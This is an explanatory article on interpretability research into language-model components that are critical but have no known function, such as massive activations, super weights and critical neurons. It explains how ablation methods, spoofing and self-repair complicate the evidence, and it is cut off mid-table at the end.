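# Components that are critical to a model yet have no interpretable function

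## What makes a component critical, and when is its function known?

Setting four numbers to zero inside LLaMA2-7B, a Meta language model with about seven billion parameters, makes the model useless. Yet Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that these numbers are nearly the same for every input, so they can carry almost no information about the text.

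A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation. Its constants, called weights or parameters, are set by training rather than by a programmer. The intermediate results it produces on a given text are its activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers do. They usually pick a component, which is any part of the network they can isolate and alter (one weight, one activation, a neuron, an attention head, a whole layer), and ask what it is for. Some components have a known function. Induction heads, for instance, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Many other components have no known function yet, and the model cannot work without a few of these.

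### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) uses Meta's Llama family as its reference design because Llama strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. A channel is one numbered coordinate of the stream. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and every block does the same thing with its result:

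$$\mathbf{h}_{i+1} = \mathbf{h}_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}_i))$$

Each block only adds to the residual stream, so its contribution stays there until a later block adds its negative. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) also concluded that if one rotated the whole stream, along with the matrices that act on it, the model would behave exactly as before. Nothing in this design gives any channel a special status, which is partly why people were surprised to find models depending on particular channels.

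The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that run in parallel; GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use as a test subject, has 12 in each of its 12 layers. From the normalised stream, each head computes three short vectors per position: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

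$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} + M\right)$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and $M$ is a mask that rules out later tokens. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. If the weight from one token to another is large, the head "attends" to the second token. The weights must sum to one, so a head always has to attend to something.

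The feed-forward block works on each position separately:

$$F(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}) = W_{\text{down}}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde{\mathbf{h}}) \odot W_{\text{up}}\tilde{\mathbf{h}}\right)$$

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones close to zero. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of the vector inside the outer brackets is a neuron. A block typically has three or four times as many neurons as the stream has channels.

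Before each block, normalisation rescales the stream. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed the version that Llama uses:

$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{a_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(\mathbf{a})}\, g_i, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(\mathbf{a}) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of channels and $g_i$ is a gain, a learned multiplier for channel $i$. Multiply the whole input by ten and the output stays the same, which helps keep training stable. But the formula also ties the channels to one another. Take a vector of 4,096 channels, the size in LLaMA2-7B, with every value at 0.2 and every gain at one. Normalisation brings each value to 1. Now raise a single channel to 2,500. The root mean square jumps to about 39, that channel comes out at 64, and all the others come out at about 0.005. One extreme value has nearly erased everything else from the next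 block's input.

After the last block, a final normalisation and a matrix multiplication give every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Perplexity measures how badly those probabilities fit real text of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always spread its probability evenly over $k$ tokens, one of them correct, would have a perplexity of $k$. The intact LLaMA2-7B model has a perplexity of 5.47 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so its average uncertainty is equivalent to choosing among five or six equally likely tokens.

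### Looking at a component and interfering with it

The simplest way to study a head is to plot its attention pattern, the table of weights $A$ for some text. The pattern shows which words the head links, but not what content it moves between them, and Elhage and colleagues showed that the two are separable. The pattern also doesn't show whether the model's output depends on the head. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) therefore treats attention maps as a source of hypotheses that researchers have to check by intervening.

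A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a model's internal values. For example, they might record the residual stream at layer 10 for thousands of sentences, label each sentence as past or present tense, and fit a linear classifier to the recordings. If the classifier does well on new sentences, information about tense is present at layer 10 in an accessible form. It is less clear what else a good score shows, and *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists several things researchers have taken it to measure, including the quality of the representation and the ease of extracting information from it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that later layers may never use the information a probe finds, because it can be left over from earlier processing. The probe may also have learned to detect something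 else that correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech.

Ablation replaces a component's value while the model runs (with zero, with its average, or with its value on another input) and measures how much performance changes. A component is critical if ablating it greatly worsens the model. Barez and colleagues put a number on this, which they call necessity:

$$\text{Necessity} = 1 - \frac{\text{performance with the component ablated}}{\text{performance of the intact model}}$$

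A score near 1 means that ablation removes almost all of the behaviour. The score depends on the replacement value, so a component is critical only with respect to a particular kind of ablation.

### Five rungs of evidence

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) ranks the claims one can make about a component from weakest to strongest.

| Rung | What a researcher can say | What is still open |
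|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The component's values vary along with some property or behaviour | Whether something else drives both |
| Decodability | A probe can recover the property from those values | Whether the model uses it |
| Intervention effect | Changing the component changes the output | Whether the effect belongs to one task or to all |
| Specific causal contribution | The change affects one task more than others | How the component contributes |
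| Mechanistic role | What the component computes, and how that produces the behaviour | Whether the account holds on all inputs |

Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small gives solid evidence of an intervention effect. The model was given four random words and then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang zero-ablated each of the 144 attention heads in turn, picked the five whose removal most reduced performance on half of the examples, and measured their effect on the other half. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. For five heads drawn at random, the average reduction was 0.029, and none of 1,000 such draws had as large an effect as the chosen five.

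To test whether the heads matter specifically for copying, Huang subtracted the damage that the same ablations did on arithmetic prompts. The remaining damage was greater than that from ablating random heads, but the evidence for this difference was only suggestive (p = 0.078) and was weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). The heads may matter for copying, or removing them may disrupt the model in general. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, the contrast was clear (p = 0.001), but even there Huang does not claim to know what the heads compute. Finding out would require further work, such as copying activations from one run into another or testing how the effect depends on the input.

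*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument with an older ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its three levels are association, intervention, and counterfactual claims about what would have happened on one particular input. The paper's example is a model's refusal of harmful requests. An accurate probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. Changing the layer and seeing refusals rise or fall shows an effect under the tested conditions, but doesn't identify the refusal mechanism. Huang's ladder is more useful here because it has separate rungs for specificity and mechanism, which are the hard things to establish for these components.

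The four values in LLaMA2-7B have an intervention effect, the third of Huang's five rungs, as large as any on record. They lack correlation and decodability, the first two rungs, because a number that hardly varies correlates with hardly anything and gives a probe nothing to decode. They also fall short of the next rung, specificity, which Barez and colleagues define as a component's effect on one behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on all the behaviours tested. If an ablation wrecks ten behaviours equally, the component's specificity for each is one tenth, the same as for a component that does equally slight damage to all ten. Researchers therefore cannot tell from ablation alone what such a component is for, and they learn less the more completely the ablation destroys the model. When researchers first reported critical components without an interpretable function, they could demonstrate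 an enormous intervention effect but nothing higher on Huang's scale. Later work has supplied part of a mechanism for some of these components.

An interpretable function is a description of what a component computes that people can understand and that predicts the component's effects on new inputs. A description that is only plausible is not enough to establish the function. Barez and colleagues propose testing explanations by checking whether people who have read one predict the model's behaviour on unseen inputs better than people who have not.

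Prediction is a demanding standard even for easy cases. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe an early attention head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two tokens of a year. The tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" back to "1". All the attention patterns they saw suggested that the head did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tested each year, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

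### Three things "no interpretable function" can mean

"No interpretable function" can mean that nobody has looked for the kind of function a component has. Most interpretability research concerns concepts that people readily recognise, and Barez and colleagues call the study of concepts that matter to a model but fit no human category "underexplored". A component that holds one of these underexplored concepts would seem to have no function.

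"No interpretable function" can also mean that researchers looked for a function and found none, or only part of one. Luger and colleagues spent considerable effort studying a middle-layer head of Claude Haiku 3.5 that responds mostly to place names. They wrote 185 sentences of the form "these five cities are all cities in this country", with one foreign city in each list. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. So the head picks out the city that doesn't belong, but on ordinary text many of its strongest responses did not fit that description, and some had nothing to do with places. The researchers concluded that they had found part of what the head does.

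Whether a search finds a component's function depends as much on the tools as on the component. Joshi and colleagues compare this to examining two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet reveals it at once.

Finally, there may be no input-dependent function to find. Across 100 texts, the largest of the extreme values in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, or about 6% of its size. An ordinary value in the same vector averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Sun, Chen and colleagues liken the extreme values to a bias, the constant $b$ in $y = Wx + b$, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues call their effect that of "implicit parameters". Asking which concept such a number represents is a mistake, much as it would be for the constant in a regression. (The text does have some influence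 on where these values occur: in LLaMA2-7B they sit at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.)

Comparing zero ablation with mean ablation helps show whether a component acts as a constant. If setting the component to zero ruins the model but setting it to its average does no harm, as with these four values, the model depends on that average and makes little use of the variation around it. If setting it to its average also ruins the model, the variation probably carries information, and researchers haven't identified it because they haven't searched enough or lack suitable tools.

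A constant can still have a purpose, but identifying a component as a constant does not reveal what that purpose is. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues wrote in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (November 2026) that the reasons for these extreme values were "not yet well understood". They propose that the values make the model's output less sensitive to small changes in its input.

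## How much does ablation reveal about what a component does?

Ablating a component means replacing its output with another value, because the layers after it still need an input. The choice of value can change the measured damage more than tenfold. Later layers may also make up for part of the loss, so an important component can look dispensable.

### What to put in the component's place

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the damage as the ablation loss gap:

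$$\Delta = L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{intact}}$$

Here $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the model's average loss on a task with the component ablated, and $L_{\text{intact}}$ is its average loss on the same task with nothing ablated. Li and Janson measure loss against the intact model's own predictions rather than the correct answers, so $L_{\text{intact}}$ is zero and the gap between the two losses is how far the ablation moves the model's output.

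Researchers mostly use five kinds of ablation. The last column of the table gives the gap for a made-up component that always outputs about 10, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model passes this output on unchanged, and the loss is squared error.

| Ablation | Value put in the component's place | Gap in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 100.01 |
| Mean | The component's average over many inputs | 0.01 |
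| Resample | Its value on another input, drawn at random | 0.02 |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched input, such as the same sentence with other names | Depends on the match |
| Optimal | The constant that gives the smallest gap | 0.01 |

Zeroing the component makes the output wrong by about 10 on every input, which raises the squared-error loss by about 100. Replacing it with its average leaves only the error from the component's own variation of 0.1, which raises the loss by 0.01. Resampling doubles that increase because the original and the replacement both vary. The optimal constant is the average, as always when the loss is squared error and the rest of the model is linear.

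Judged by zero ablation alone, this component would rank among the most important in the model, although its value contains almost no information about the input. The four extreme values in LLaMA2-7B, known as massive activations, behave similarly.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Zero ablation is still useful for testing what happens if a head is deleted to make a model smaller. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, as deleting the head would, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Mean ablation is therefore the better choice for studying what information the head carries about the text.

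Zero ablation and mean ablation give similar results for many components. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the drops in performance when each method is used to ablate the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical rule. The correlation between the two sets of drops was at least 0.988 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where average activations are close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages often differ from zero. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), knocking out five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation. The choice of method matters most for components with a large average activation, which include many of the critical components without a known function.

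### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's value can harm the model's performance. It can delete information about the input that later layers needed. It can also give later layers misleading information, which they call spoofing. The new value can make the model treat the input as a different one, or it can contradict what other components indicate, so that later layers receive a combination of values that did not occur in training.

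Their illustration is a classifier with two possible inputs, $x$ and $x'$, that relies on a single component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a reasonable prediction would give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts the component's value for $x'$ while the model is processing $x$, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong label, and the loss is infinite. The inserted value is one the component normally takes, so avoiding unusual activations isn't enough to avoid spoofing.

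Counterfactual ablation can have the same problem. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) compares it with zero and mean ablation on Qwen2.5-32B, using neurons that matter for particular domains. Counterfactual ablation lowered accuracy the most, which the paper attributes to its replacement values being "actively misleading". With all three methods, though, neurons from the tested domain mattered more than neurons from other domains.

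If the aim is to measure only the effect of deletion, the best replacement is the uninformative value that does the least harm. Li and Janson call a method a total ablation if its replacement is independent of the input, as in zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation. Counterfactual ablation is not total because its replacement comes from an input matched to the current one and may carry information about it.

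The proof that optimal ablation has the smallest gap of any total ablation is short. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the component is stuck at the constant $a$ for every input. A total ablation draws its replacement $A$ from some distribution. For zero ablation that distribution contains a single value, and for resample ablation it contains all the values the component takes. Since $A$ is independent of the input, the expected loss once $A$ has come out as $a$ is just $g(a)$. The method's gap is therefore the average of $g$ over its replacements. Optimal ablation uses the constant $a^*$ at which $g$ is lowest, and no average of a set of numbers can be below the smallest of them:

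$$\Delta_{\text{opt}} = g(a^*) \le \mathbb{E}_A[g(A)] = \Delta$$

Every total ablation removes all the information the component's value carries about the input, so if one does more damage than optimal ablation, the extra damage must come from its replacement value. This extra damage, $\Delta - \Delta_{\text{opt}}$, is all spoofing. The damage from optimal ablation, $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$, can also include some spoofing, because there may be no constant that later layers treat as neutral.

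Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small with the indirect-object task, one of the tasks interpretability researchers have studied most. Given a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", the model should continue with "John". They ablated each of the 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks in turn. For the median component, the optimal gap was 11.1% of the zero-ablation gap, 17.7% of the resample gap and 33.0% of the mean-ablation gap. By this measure, spoofing accounted for nearly nine tenths of the median component's zero-ablation gap.

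The methods also ranked the components differently. Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation as a reference because, on this task, it is easy to swap the names without changing the rest of the sentence. The rank correlation with the reference ranking was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

These percentages don't cover ablation at the first token, where massive activations mainly sit. Li and Janson did not replace any values there under zero or optimal ablation. The first token is the same padding symbol in every prompt, so a component's value there is a constant, which they regarded as part of the architecture. The experiment therefore shows how much zero ablation exaggerates the importance of ordinary components, but it doesn't test how much the model depends on those constants.

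Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that minimizes the model's loss, so it would give a component whose output never changes a loss gap of zero. This correctly indicates that the component carries no information about the input, but it is misleading about whether the model can run without the component.

Finding the best constant also takes computation. For each component separately, *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's average and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

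The choice of ablation method can change how good an explanation looks. Researchers often explain a behaviour with a circuit, a small set of components that they believe produces it, and test the circuit by ablating everything else. For the indirect-object task, Li and Janson compared the circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand with the best circuits an algorithm could find. Under mean, resample and counterfactual ablation, the algorithm found circuits that were no larger than the handmade one and had a gap from the full model about 84% smaller, which made the handmade circuit look poor. Under optimal ablation, the gap was only 29% smaller.

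But a better replacement value can't make up for components the circuit omits. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tests whether circuits make the same mistakes as the full model. Large disagreements remained on the indirect-object task even with optimal ablation. Adding 63 omitted combinations of head and position to the circuit raised its agreement with the model's errors from 14.2% to 75.1%.

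### Ablating the wrong quantity

All of this assumes that the researcher has ablated the intended component, but Huang found a program that ablated something else. GPT-2's attention block joins the outputs of its 12 heads end to end in one long vector, then multiplies that vector by an output matrix. Removing one head requires setting its part of the vector to zero before the multiplication. The program set a slice to zero after the multiplication, when the matrix had already mixed the heads' outputs together. It therefore deleted an arbitrary part of the mixture and attributed the effect to a single head.

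Huang ran both versions on copying random words. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the faulty version's effects had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two versions shared none of their five most important heads. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001, and the top five again did not overlap. The mistake is easy to make because the block's final output is the most obvious place to intervene.

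The choice of performance measure can also hide damage. GPT-2 small answered 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly and none of the arithmetic prompts used for comparison. Ablation couldn't lower its accuracy on the arithmetic prompts, and could make it much less confident on the copying prompts without changing any answers. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer instead.

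Even with the right quantity and a sensitive measure, the evidence that the five heads matter specifically for copying did not hold up. Ablating them reduced log-probability more on copying than on arithmetic, but the difference shrank from 0.139 in the first run to 0.056 in the larger rerun. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, which all later layers depend on, so general disruption is a plausible explanation. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the damage may also come from spoofing.

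### Self-repair

Ablation can also understate a component's importance. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind model. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played, and looked at its preferred answer's logit, the score a token gets before softmax turns scores into probabilities.

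"The Hydra Effect" measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the layer is ablated and the change carries through the rest of the model. The paper used resample ablation, which replaced the layer's output with values from 15 other prompts. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

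Later layers compensated for the ablated ones. In one example, after McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention block in layer 18, the attention block in layer 20 contributed more. Some late feed-forward blocks normally lower the favoured answer's logit, and they lowered it less when the answer had less support. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23, compensation accounted for 92% of the variance in how later layers' contributions changed.

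An earlier suggestion was that models learn to do this from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. But Chinchilla 7B does it too and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general cause.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) resample-ablated each attention head in Pythia-1B, an open model, one at a time on a million tokens of its training data. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

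Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, meaning that other components partly made up for a head when it was ablated. The amount of repair for the same head varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. If other components fully make up for a head with a large direct effect, it is hard to tell whether the head is unimportant or is important but has backups. Rushing and Nanda think ablation can still identify the most important heads in most cases, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when ablation greatly understates their importance.

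Part of the repair comes from normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its overall size before the model computes its logits. The output of a head that strongly supports the right answer tends to point in the same direction as much of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. Dividing by a smaller number then enlarges everything that remains, and the answer regains some of its logit without any other component taking over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this effect amounts to about 30% of a head's direct effect. They advise against zero ablation partly because it changes the size of the stream the most.

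Another part comes from neurons that partly cancel the head's output. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit drops by only $0.3x$.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like self-repair is in general the fading of opposition from later components that were active all along. They had four models judge statements true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each carried over half of the effect on the verdict. They then set those neurons to a series of values, from the normal one to the one for the opposite verdict, and measured how later components responded. For 68 of the 81 later components they tested, the contribution changed roughly in a straight line, whereas the contribution of a backup that switched on only when the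 signal was lost would have stayed flat and then risen. Of the 68, 52 pulled against the main neurons in proportion to their signal, so their opposition faded as the signal did.

On this scale, zero, mean and resample ablation each remove an uncontrolled amount of signal that differs from prompt to prompt. Ahmad and colleagues also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. This doesn't contradict the 30% figure, because they replaced a component's value with its value for the opposite verdict, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream. Their evidence comes mainly from one task and from components chosen because their weights related to truth or falsity, so it is too early to conclude that all self-repair has this cause.

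Testing components one at a time can miss important ones. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) revisited the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where three heads do most of the copying of the right name. The intact model scores the right name 2.57 logits above the wrong one. Ablating all three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backup and main heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

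Gong and colleagues also proved that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component while the main heads are in place. Both can have the same activations and gradients, and ablating either one alone changes nothing. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once with the main heads present and once without them, and measure how much its effect grows. Given one of the eight backups and one other head, both chosen at random, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model.

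Self-repair may matter less in larger models. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) zero-ablated name-retrieving heads in six Pythia models and compared the models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model made up for the entire loss, while the 12-billion-parameter model still lost about 0.38 logits. Much of the difference came from heads that lower the favoured name's score, and lower it less when that name loses support. Before the ablation, these heads subtracted the equivalent of about 25% of the final margin in the small model and about 5% in the large one. If the same holds for other tasks, ablations understate importance more in GPT-2 small than in current models.

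### When the mechanism is already known

Biologists have interpreted lesions for much longer than anyone has ablated language models, and they have met similar problems. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites work on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbed downstream circuits, which made the region look more necessary for singing than it was. Ablating a trained network resembles the sudden silencing because the weights stay fixed, so the network cannot relearn.

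Nobody fully understands a brain or a language model, so a lesion study of either can't be checked against a complete explanation. For *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) instead studied the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors whose every part engineers understand. A nearly identical version powered the Atari game console. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip, removed one transistor at a time and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

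Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game, but Jonas and Kording say it would be "grossly misleading" to conclude that one of these is a "Donkey Kong transistor". The transistors belong to simple circuits, such as adders, that a game may or may not need.

The 1,560 transistors that every game needs are the closest match to a language model's critical components. The experiment shows only that they are necessary, yet each has a well-understood function. So if ablation doesn't show what a critical component does, that isn't evidence that the component has no intelligible function. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation instead of running a whole game.

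## How few weights or neurons can disable a language model?

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found one weight in Llama-7B, an early Meta model, whose removal left the model producing gibberish. They called it a super weight. Most weights in a language model can be removed one at a time without noticeable effect. Language models tolerate damage much better than the MOS 6502, in which nearly half of the transistors were necessary for every game.

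### Locating a super weight

All the super weights that Yu and colleagues found are in down-projection matrices, the $W_{\text{down}}$ that turns a feed-forward block's neurons into an update for the residual stream. Let $X_{ik}$ be the value of neuron $k$ at token $i$, and $W_{jk}$ the weight from that neuron to channel $j$. The block then adds this amount to channel $j$:

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k X_{ik} W_{jk}$$

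Thousands of neurons normally contribute to the sum. If one neuron's value and its weight are both exceptionally large, their product dominates the sum, and $Y_{ij} \approx X_{ik}W_{jk}$. The position of the spike in the matrix's input is then $k$, and the position of the spike in its output is $j$.

Yu and colleagues ran a single prompt through Llama-7B and recorded the largest input and output of the down-projection in every layer. Both spiked in layer 2, counting from 0. The input spike was at neuron 7003 and the output spike at channel 3968, so the super weight is the weight connecting them. To find any other super weights, they set this one to zero and repeated the search until the large spikes disappeared.

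Most of the models examined have no more than three super weights. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, has the most, with six connecting two neurons to three channels. In Llama-30B and OLMo-7B, all the super weights write to one channel. The paper describes super weights as "always in an early layer", but its list includes one in layer 24 of OLMo-7B, which has 32 layers. The chat versions of LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, which were trained to follow instructions, have their super weights at the same coordinates as the original models.

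### What happens to Llama-7B

Yu and colleagues compared four conditions. Accuracy is the average over seven tests of question answering and text completion, and perplexity is on WikiText.

| Condition | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| The 7,000 largest other weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

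The 7,000 weights in the control include some that are larger than the super weight, so size alone doesn't make a weight critical. (The paper's abstract puts the rise in perplexity at three orders of magnitude. The measured rise is 214-fold, which is closer to two.)

The output spike that identifies a super weight is a massive activation, and removing the weight shrinks it by 75%. To test whether this explains the collapse, Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation where it first appears. This recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, but perplexity remained very high, at 721. Restoring the activation reversed only about 10% of the increase in loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The 42% figure is itself uncertain, because two of the seven accuracy scores in this condition match the intact model's to two decimal places. That is strange for a model with such high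 perplexity and may be a copying error.

Some of the remaining damage probably comes from other tokens, because the weight contributes to channel 3968 at every token and the experiment restored only one value. Some may also be spoofing, since later layers never received such inputs in training. Mean and resample ablation can't help separate these two causes here, because a weight has the same value on every input.

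Yu and colleagues also found that removing the super weight from Llama-7B made it give "the" about twice its usual probability, a full stop five times and a comma ten times. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word is "the", at 9.0%. They conclude that super weights suppress such common words. But any damage that kept a model from using the context would push its predictions towards common words, so the shift may be a symptom of the collapse rather than evidence of the weight's function.

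Some quantization methods, which shrink a model by storing its weights with fewer digits, protected super weights before anyone had identified them. One popular method, AWQ, scales up the super weight of Llama-7B by a factor of 12 before rounding, and another, SqueezeLLM, stores it at full precision.

### Do all models have them?

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on ten models. They used coordinates from Yu and colleagues for five of them, and all five collapsed. OLMo-1B's perplexity rose from 13.09 to 47,951. OLMo-7B's rose from 9.59 to 42,024, although they zeroed only two of its four listed super weights. Phi-3-mini's perplexity reached 3,543, and the values for Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B overflowed to infinity.

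In the other five models, they zeroed the two largest weights in the down-projections and saw no effect. They conclude in their abstract that the damage "does not universally apply to all LLMs". This doesn't follow, because a search by size could easily miss a super weight. Yu and colleagues select weights by activation spikes instead, and some weights larger than Llama-7B's super weight had turned out to be dispensable.

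The experiment missed super weights in at least one of the five models, Llama-3.2-1B. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, searched that model for activation spikes and found four super weights in layer 1, all leading from the same neuron. Zeroing them made the model produce repetitive, uninformative text. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) independently traces the model's massive activations to the same layer. The experiment does not establish whether the other four models have super weights.

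Subramanian and colleagues found that the same nine weights in OLMo-1B produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 WikiText passages they tested, which shows that the spikes aren't an accident of the prompt. Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so a weight can reliably produce a spike without anyone having shown that it is critical.

OLMo-7B also shows that a model can lose the ability to write but keep much of its knowledge. After the ablation, it still correctly answered 60.5% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, down from 73.3% before. Guessing would get about 25%. The model can take this test without writing, because it only has to score the right answer above three wrong ones.

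### Training only the critical weights

Subramanian and colleagues tried to adapt models efficiently by training only the critical weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them, and freezing the rest. Accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to the level of guessing in both OLMo models. Also training each weight's neighbours in the matrix, for up to 36,864 weights in total, didn't help.

In a control experiment run only once, training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in OLMo-1B's down-projections raised the model's accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%. Low-rank adaptation, a standard method that adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to a whole weight matrix, reached 68.8% when applied to the same down-projections.

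They infer that important weights depend on coordinated changes in the rest of their layer. Step size is another possible explanation. They used one learning rate throughout, and the model's output is much more sensitive to these weights than to typical ones, so steps that suit random weights may have been too large for important ones. The result is also weak evidence about super weights in particular. OLMo-1B has two known super weights and OLMo-7B has four, so nearly all the weights in the training sets were large weights rather than super weights.

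### Small sets of critical neurons

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for critical neurons rather than weights. In the first stage, they took a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, added random noise to its token vectors 100 times, and scored each neuron by how far its activation moved on average:

$$\text{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|A_s^{\text{clean}} - A_{i,s}^{\text{noisy}}\right|$$

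Here $A_s^{\text{clean}}$ is the activation of neuron $s$ on the original passage, $A_{i,s}^{\text{noisy}}$ is its activation on the $i$th noisy copy, and $K$ is 100. In the second stage, they zeroed the highest-scoring neuron, then the top two, then the top three, and stopped when perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

The search succeeded in all 21 models they tried, which had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, but the number of neurons and the damage varied widely:

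| Model | Neurons zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 × 10⁶ |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 | 17.74 | 1.58 × 10⁶ |
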